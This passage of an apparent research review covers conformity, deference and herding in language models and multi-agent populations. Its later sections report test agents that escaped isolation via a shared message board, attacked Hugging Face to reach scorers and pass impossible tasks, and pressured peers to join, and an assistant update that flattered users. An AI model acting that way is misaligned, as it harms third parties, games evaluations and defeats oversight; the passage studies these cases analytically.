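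The model gave ratings in one test and placed bets in the other, but only the bets came with a track record. Someone can trust cardiologists in general and still bet against one who has been wrong half the time. Isolating the effect of choosing would require including the same ten cases in both prompts and changing only whether the model has to rate or bet.

The mismatch also did not last into the newer models. Their average ratings were close to neutral, although they now rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. Their bets mostly followed the record, and the remaining preference for algorithms was not quite statistically significant. If anything, they favoured algorithms slightly more in their ratings than in their bets. The table suggests that much of the change came from better use of the record, since a model that can tell who has been right has less need to rely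 on a label.

### When a report of a bias produces it

A description of a bias can also influence a choice that follows it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, showed this with loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Loss aversion is not a social learning bias, since a person can have it without knowing what others do, but the method is still relevant to social biases because the models learn how other people behaved.

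They offered GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B a series of coin tosses that would win $6 or lose a stated amount. To estimate how much weight a model gave to losses, they divided the gain by the smallest loss it refused and by the largest it accepted, then averaged the two. A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 gets

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{6}{5} + \frac{6}{4}\right) = 1.35.$$

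A $\lambda$ of 1 means that losses and gains count equally. Before making these choices, each model received the abstract of one of three reviews of research on people. GPT-4o's $\lambda$ was 1.09 without an abstract, 1.79 after the abstract of a review that reported an average of 1.96, and 1.04 after the abstract of one that reported 1.07. Qwen's values moved in the same direction, but only from 1.05 to 1.17. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with the full papers, although the papers treat loss aversion as a bias.

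The prompt exaggerates this effect. It told the models to answer using only the information provided, which mainly described how people behave. The group that saw no abstract didn't get this instruction. In a related experiment without the instruction, a description of an invented study still influenced both models. Qwen's value was 1.74 after a report that people had avoided losses and about 0.94 after a report that they had sought gains.

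Changing the size of the invented study from 43 participants to 10,583 made almost no difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as a sign of shallow copying. But a sample of 43 is enough to establish that a lottery is unpopular if 75% reject it, though not if 55% do. All of these effects came from text in the prompt, so they do not show that papers in the training data have made models loss averse.

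Two further experiments come closer to social learning. Both used two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and the models were told that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 of one currency or the other and a guaranteed amount in one currency. In 37.5% of runs, the model took a guaranteed 10 in the popular currency but not in the unpopular one. When the guaranteed amount was 5, this figure fell to 17.0%.

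Copying the public's preference can be sensible, because people may have a reason for it that the prompt omits. The second currency experiment was designed to remove this justification. Its prompt described people preferring 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the two currencies were worth the same. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. However, the prompt began with a statement that people treat the currencies differently, and a reader might reasonably take the reported preferences as illustrating this. The result is therefore weaker evidence of illogical copying than it seems.

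Models might also copy social biases that they read people have. For example, a report that most people yield to a majority might make a model yield more. The effect should be weaker when the model knows the right answer, because a choice between lotteries, unlike a question with a right answer, is partly a matter of taste, and the copying of currency preferences declined when it cost more. Researchers could test this by showing a model a report that people conform on either 10% or 60% of trials, then asking it unrelated questions on which a group gives wrong answers.

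### Yes-saying that models did not copy

The training text also contains many reports of human biases, but this doesn't guarantee that a model will have them. In surveys, people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. One explanation is that they don't want to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire, which would make this tendency a form of normative influence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for it, using questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish.

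The neutral version of a question asked, for example, whether a clause was valid or void. Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?" or whether the model agreed or disagreed that the clause was valid. The table shows how often each model accepted the statement across 3,394 English questions, calculated from the published counts. In the last row, accepting the statement means answering "no".

| Wording | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
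|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of two options | 86% | 80% | 88% | 52% | 63% |
| "Is this…?" | 59% | 38% | 71% | 37% | 37% |
| "Do you agree…?" | 67% | 42% | 75% | 38% | 42% |
| "Don't you agree…?" | 75% | 49% | 80% | 42% | 47% |
| "Do you disagree…?" | 41% | 22% | 47% | 8% | 43% |

All five models accepted fewer statements when the choice became a yes/no question, whereas a bias towards saying yes should have made them accept more. The counts fit better with a tendency to reject a statement when asked to judge it than with Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" regardless of its meaning. In the last row, answering "no" meant accepting the statement, so a preference for "no" would have raised acceptance above the neutral version, but acceptance fell. Braun compared the number of "no" answers there with how often models had chosen the second option in the neutral version,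 although "no" now stood for the first.

In English, the models may still have deferred to the asker. All five accepted more statements when the question began with "Do you agree" than with "Is this", and more again with "Don't you agree", which implies that the asker agrees. The wording had no consistent effect in German or Polish. Braun tried only one phrasing of each version, and the answer to a negative question can be ambiguous, so this pattern needs a separate test.

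### Unbiased answers and stereotyped characters

A mismatch can also go the other way. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) tested models for stereotypes about gender, race and politics. To test what a model said, they described a decision, such as leaving home before a flood, and asked which group the person probably belonged to, allowing "unknown" as an answer. To test what the model did, they had it invent characters from each group, 100 at a time, and then make the decision as each character.

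GPT-4o showed a significant bias in only one of 12 cases when asked directly, but in 11 of 12 when it acted as the characters. In a scenario about compliance with authority, the characters had to decide whether to join a protest after an official safety group advised against it. Of the 100 Asian characters, 99 stayed away, while every Black and Native American character joined.

These "actions" are role-play, so they show that GPT-4o uses stereotypes about who obeys when it writes characters, not whether it would obey the safety group itself. The method encouraged this, because the model first described how likely each character was to comply and under what circumstances. When the characters in the flood scenario had only a name and a group label, the differences by race and gender in GPT-4o's role-play were no longer significant.

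GPT-3 showed the opposite pattern, with bias in all 12 cases when asked but in only two when it acted. This could mean that the model can describe a bias without having it. But the model may also have been too weak to play its characters differently, since Li and colleagues found that most of them reacted the same way whatever their description. The absence of a bias from a model's choices is therefore informative only if the model can do the task well enough for the bias to show.

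### Famous experiments in the training text

Asch's and Milgram's experiments appear in textbooks and popular articles, usually with their results. This creates a problem of contamination, where a model's training data contain the test or its answers. If a model recognises Asch's three lines, it may reproduce the conformity that made the experiment famous. It could also resist the group, because the same textbooks explain the deception.

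*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested for contamination by changing what the prompt revealed about the experiment. Five scripted participants chose the same wrong line before the model answered. Some prompts presented this as a routine task, while others told the model it was taking part in a replication of Asch's conformity experiment. Bose also replaced the lines with strings of symbols and sometimes described the model as someone who "values group harmony highly".

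| Prompt | gpt-oss-120B, lines | gpt-oss-120B, symbols | Llama 3.3 70B, lines | Llama 3.3 70B, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Experiment named | 83.3% | 39.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Experiment named, agreeable character | 96.7% | 85.8% | 46.2% | 3.8% |

In some replies, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B gave the right answer and then wrote that it was following the group, so its conformity did not seem to come from misjudging the lines. Telling a model that it is a participant in Asch's experiment comes close to asking it to act like one, so the high conformity rates mostly measure simulation of a participant. Giving the model an agreeable character also comes close to telling it to conform, which may explain why this had an effect here when the agreeable prompt used by Han and colleagues did not.

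The zeros in the first row are evidence against a simple contamination explanation, because Asch's task alone did not produce his result, even with his lines and a unanimous group. But the task was easy, so the zeros do not show that these models never conform. Hussain and Nielbo found high rates of conformity on difficult questions that did not resemble Asch's.

Other evidence also suggests that models don't reproduce a study's results just because the study is famous. *CogGym* (2026) asked models to name the paper behind each of its experiments. Open-weight models gave the exact title 0.11% of the time and proprietary models 3.26%, and recognition did not seem to affect how closely a model matched human results. However, a model could know Asch's procedure and finding without knowing the title of his paper. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, ran ten models through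 12 foundational studies and found limited and inconsistent agreement with the original conclusions. If models simply recalled published results, they should have done better on studies this well known.

### What the remedies leave open

The usual remedy is to use a new scenario. *Machine Psychology* (2023) recommends keeping an experiment's structure while changing its wording, characters and actions, or having a program generate the tasks. A model can still apply the general lesson of the original experiment, as in Aher and colleagues' new obedience scenario. Bose found a possible example in the framing effect, in which people's choices depend on whether the same outcomes are presented as gains or losses. When the prompt named the effect, the effect was larger in an invented scenario (0.79) than in the textbook one (0.62). The model could not have memorised a result for the invented scenario,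 but it may have learned what framing experiments are supposed to show.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to memory. In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), Aya-23's result on a moral dilemma about a runaway trolley went from 2.8% to 100% when the dilemma was reworded without changing its meaning. A single rewording therefore can't show that memory caused the original result. Researchers need to test several to see how much the answers vary for other reasons.

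Another drawback of invented content is that the model has no prior information about it. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B an arbitrary number before asking it to estimate a quantity. The number had no effect when the model had learned the quantity in training, but when the quantity was invented, the model largely repeated the number, which was the only information it had. A conformity test with an invented fruit would therefore have to present the group's votes as coin tosses, so that they carry no information about the fruit.

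Even if a prompt omits Asch's name, a model may still recognize a conformity test when several people give the same wrong answer. Bose proposes giving the task a false label, such as calling a conformity test a study of estimation. If the model then shows the bias named in the label, it is following the label, but if it conforms without any mention of conformity, it is less likely to be doing so.

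Testing base models helps separate the effects of text from those of post-training, but it does little to rule out contamination, because base models are trained on the same accounts of Asch and Milgram. To address both problems, researchers could train two models on text that differed only in whether it included descriptions of conformity experiments. Both training sets would keep ordinary stories about people who give in. If only the model trained on the descriptions conformed, its behaviour would probably come from the published results. This would be expensive, and the filter would have to catch passing references as well as textbook accounts.

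Invented norms avoid content a model already knows more completely than a reworded experiment does. However, a model breaking an invented norm is weak evidence that it isn't disposed to follow norms, because it may not have worked out the rule.

### People's words and choices also diverge

One objection to these comparisons is that people also often act differently from how they say they would. Doctors don't always prescribe the treatments they say they prefer, and house buyers who want a large plot may settle for a smaller one. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) argues that models trained on text by such people should have similar inconsistencies. If a mismatch between what people say and do doesn't prove that their preferences are fake, it can't prove that a model is only simulating preferences.

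Agreement between what a model says about a bias and what it does proves no more than a mismatch does, because the model could be using one stereotype for both its ratings and its bets. The direction of a mismatch is more informative. A model that sounds unbiased but makes biased choices may have learned in post-training which answers are acceptable, much as people hide opinions that would embarrass them. A model that describes a human bias but doesn't show it in its choices is less likely to have that bias, provided it can do the task.

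The best evidence of bias comes from comparing choices with other choices. Li and colleagues describe a well-known study in which hiring managers responded differently to résumés depending on the applicant's apparent background, although their survey answers had shown no such bias. The pattern in their responses to many applications was the evidence of bias, and the survey showed only that asking them would not have revealed it.

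By this standard, gpt-oss-120B's agreement with Asch's majority is a poor candidate for a disposition, because it disappeared when the prompt no longer named the experiment. The 2024 models' preference for algorithms, which is the opposite of the human bias, is a better candidate because it was significant in 35 of 48 combinations of model and task. The trust in advisers that Robinson and colleagues found is also a better candidate, because it appeared in several kinds of task, even though the models rated the bad advice low.

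## Groups of agents and deployed assistants

In most experiments on conformity and deference, a researcher writes the group's answers in advance. When models respond to each other instead, each choice becomes part of the next model's input, so a weak tendency to follow others can lead the whole group to agree. But copies of one model also tend to give the same answer to the same prompt without seeing each other's answers, because they have the same weights.

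In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of Llama 3 70B play a game in which each tried to pick the same letter of the alphabet as its partner. Whole populations settled on "A", but the agents had also overwhelmingly picked "A" on their first move, before they had seen anyone else's choice. To measure social influence, researchers therefore need to know what the agents would have picked on their own, because agreement can also come from a preference the agents already shared.

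### Settling on a letter

The main experiments left out "A" and offered either ten letters or two. Each population had 24 copies of one model. The software repeatedly drew two of them at random and asked each for a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its own choices, its partners' choices and the points from its last five rounds.

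When agents chose from ten letters, most early encounters failed, but populations of all four models eventually agreed on one letter. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. The two-letter games, with Q and M, show how agents reach agreement. A Llama 3.1 70B agent whose first letter matched its partner's repeated it 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time.

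This is copying, but the points are enough to explain it. It also can't be conformity to a group, because the prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2 without mentioning a population. The rule is a poor one for that game, because if the same two players met again after a mismatch, both would switch and mismatch again. It works only because the software keeps changing the partners, which the agents aren't told.

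Ashery and colleagues were most interested in which letter became the convention. The table shows how often agents chose M on their first move, how many of 40 populations settled on M, and how large a committed share of the population could overturn each convention once everyone had adopted it. Committed agents always play the other letter.

| Model | First choices of M | Populations that settled on M | Committed share needed to overturn Q | Committed share needed to overturn M |
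|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 46% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 2% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 0% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |

No model had a significant preference on the first move, but the Llama populations almost always settled on M. Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that arises among individually unbiased agents. However, the agents are unbiased only when their memory is empty. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The preference for M was therefore already in the weights but appeared only after a certain history, so a test with a single prompt would have missed it.

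The evidence for Claude is weaker. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, and Claude's two conventions were equally hard to overturn.

They also tested the base version of Llama 3.1, using strings of random characters as names. It favoured one string by the second round, so they conclude that the bias doesn't require post-training. But the base model hardly copied at all. Averaged over the two possible mismatches, it adopted its partner's string about 44% of the time, and it repeated a successful string only about 58% of the time. The copying that creates conventions may therefore come mainly from post-training. This is only weak evidence, because the game's instructions suit an assistant better than a base model, and the researchers had compressed the base model to run it.

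### Overturning a convention

In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change a group's convention. Some tipping point should exist even if agents only want to match their partners. Suppose each ordinary agent plays whatever most of its last five partners played. If a share $c$ of a large population is committed to M and a share $x$ currently plays M, the next share is

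$$x' = c + (1-c)\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}x^k(1-x)^{5-k}.$$

The sum is the chance that at least three of an agent's last five partners played M. With 16% committed agents, the share playing M levels off at about 23%. With 17%, it slowly passes that point and then rises to 100%. Claude's threshold of 21% is close to what this simple rule predicts, so we can explain it without assuming that Claude gives special weight to a committed minority.

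The Llama thresholds differ from the prediction in both directions, largely because these models are biased towards M. One committed agent among 48 was enough to move Llama 3 from Q to M, though this result comes from only three runs with a shorter memory. Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed agents. In these cases, a committed minority mostly sped up a change that the models' bias already favoured.

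### Following a running total

Hashemi and colleagues tested for herding by measuring what agents do alone before letting them see one another's choices. They adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs from several separate online markets. In some markets, people could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

The new study used the titles and lyrics of 48 computer-generated songs. Each agent chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 separate "worlds". In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw no information about the other agents. In eight worlds, each of 720 agents saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, with the titles in random order. In another eight, agents also saw these counts, but the most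 recommended songs came first.

Shared weights have a large effect here even when agents can't influence each other. The researchers used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song gets the same share, to measure how unequally recommendations were spread over the songs. In the independent worlds, it averaged 0.45 for the models, compared with 0.19 for people in the Music Lab. It rose to 0.71 when agents saw the counts and 0.79 when the counts also determined the order of the songs.

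Shared weights cannot explain that rise, or why different songs won in different worlds, because the weights are the same in every world. If agents only followed their own tastes, all eight worlds would have had roughly the same winners. But for every model, a song's share differed far more between worlds, on average, when agents could see the counts.

Early choices had a lasting effect. The researchers correlated each song's share with its share in the independent world. They also correlated the choices of the first 30 agents with those of all later agents in the same world. The table shows some of the results.

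| Population | Independent choices, counts shown | First 30, counts shown | Independent choices, counts also set the order | First 30, counts also set the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

All the agents are copies of the same model, so the first 30 agents' choices would predict the later agents' choices to some degree even without influence. They are evidence of influence only if they predict the later choices better than the independent world does. They did in 12 of the 13 models when agents saw the counts, and in all 13 when the counts also set the order. With Gemma 3 4B, later agents almost perfectly reproduced whatever ranking the first 30 happened to produce.

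The study measured how far each world's recommendations diverged from the independent ones. It did not classify worlds as cascades, so it gives no cascade rate. On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as people when only the counts were visible, and four times as much when the counts also set the order. More capable models diverged less. In the second condition, the rank correlation between divergence and a general index of capability was −0.85, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure. The newest systems are more capable than any in the study, so they may herd less on this task.

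Following the recommendation counts is partly sensible, because an agent that must pick four of 48 titles has little other information, and a recommendation suggests that someone read the lyrics and liked them. But a song may have no recommendations because nobody has opened it, and many later recommendations depend on earlier ones, so each additional one deserves less weight.

People seemed to partly correct for this. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, later choices agreed better with independent tastes than earlier ones had. Among the models, agreement rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero when the counts set the order. The comparison with people is rough, because they listened to different songs, decided how many to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them.

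One option can also come to dominate without the extra weight on majorities that defines conformist transmission. Suppose two equally good songs start with one recommendation each, and every new agent recommends one of them with a probability equal to its current share of recommendations. The first song's final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, because the first few choices can decide the outcome.

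Another possible explanation is that the agents were simulating the people described in their prompts. Every agent's prompt gave it an age, a gender, a country and favourite kinds of music. A model asked to be a 19-year-old pop fan may choose popular songs because it expects such a fan to do so.

Data from agents that already interact online usually include no world independent of the agents. Hashemi and colleagues cite analyses of Chirper.ai, a social network for language-model agents, that found signs of social influence among about 32,000 agents. The agents also tended to connect with others like themselves, so two agents with the same weights and similar prompts might post similar things and become connected without either influencing the other.

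### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the messages and the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

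The agents soon treated one another as members of a group. They called each other "peers", referred to a "collective" and took names based on their tasks. Agents with identical tasks formed teams. Many shared findings that could not improve their own results, and some ran tests that risked ruining their own results.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim something as its "owner", ask others to "hold", or "veto" a plan. When the owner of one file stopped answering, another agent looked at how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent noted that many others were breaking a hold but decided to keep to it, so it was not just copying what most of the group did.

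The rules did not always work, and one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. The agents also did not have to invent the ideas behind the rules, since software teams already have owners and holds, and people have written a great deal about both. The models may have been applying norms they already knew, as in the group chats that Jacniacki and Bilski simulated, whereas models did much worse with the arbitrary norms of *NormGym*.

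The spread of personal mailboxes on the board shows how hard it is to tell influence from the effects of shared weights. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox for itself, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea when the main list became too long, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Later, a third agent looked at someone's inbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention and made its own. The third agent clearly copied, but the first two seem to have invented the mailbox independently. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, so one would expect them to have similar ideas in similar situations.

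### Pressure to join, and agents that stayed out

Some agents put pressure on others. One agent had promised to run a test that would probably make it fail its own task, reasoning, "We should obey collective." It then tried to put the test off for two hours. Another agent told it to keep its promise, saying that the first agent's own result was already worthless and the information would help hundreds. The first agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it apparently went ahead, citing fairness and the value to others.

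This resembles normative influence more closely than most of the laboratory results, because the agent received real requests from other agents rather than a story about colleagues or a career. But the message also contained an argument that helping the others was reasonable if the agent had nothing left to lose. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent with that training might treat another agent's request as an instruction even if it had no tendency to seek acceptance.

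During the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them joined in. Most did so soon after one agent reported a breakthrough. To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest period. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the test would score them, or getting access to the scorer | 97 |
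| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective, or returning a favour | 21 |

Task incentives explain much of the joining. Many agents had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way, and they hoped to learn how to get a passing score anyway. The breakthrough also made the attack look more useful, so a sudden rush to join does not show that agents followed the crowd. Still, agents sometimes cited others' participation as a justification. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

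Very few agents are known to have refused. One concluded that it should keep away because another agent was engaged in malicious activity. A second kept taking part but, because of the ethical risk, avoided actions that could have disrupted Hugging Face's machines. Group norms could also restrain an agent. When one asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. The fewer than 10% of agents that did not quickly join may have had other reasons, such as being busy with a different project.

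Soffer and colleagues cite the incident as an example of a shared group identity with strong pressure to conform. In their controlled tests, however, models conformed only slightly more when they shared a group with the majority, and the effect mostly faded when models reasoned first, as the agents in the incident did. Identity may matter more over several days of cooperation than in a single prompt, but we can't tell from the incident how much it mattered.

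The main difficulty is the lack of a control group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the records cover only those that found the board, so they do not show what similar agents did without it. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they did not have time to check the agents' motives in detail. A controlled version could give new agents the same impossible task in a sealed simulation, with a board that contained the same findings but reported that either 5 or 500 others had joined. If more agents joined when the board reported 500, the number of participants would have influenced them in addition to the findings.

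### An assistant that agreed too readily

Deployed assistants mostly deal with one person at a time, so the social influence to look for is deference to the user. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it was too eager to please. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

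OpenAI's update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI suspected that the changes had caused the problem in combination, though each had looked helpful on its own.

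Unlike the Hugging Face incident, the GPT-4o update allows a comparison between the versions before and after it. The two versions shared most of their training, so what GPT-4o learned from human text is unlikely to explain why it suddenly became more deferential. GPT-4o could still have learned from that text the flattering replies that the ratings then rewarded. OpenAI's account of the cause is plausible but unconfirmed, because the company changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. Its account also differs from what Blank and colleagues found in OLMo-3, which learned to capitulate largely by imitating another assistant.

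Ratings from private conversations are also weak evidence about conformity to a group, because a user who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up rewards agreement with that user, whatever other people think. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured sycophancy. A direct test would have given both versions the same false claims from users and counted how often each one agreed.
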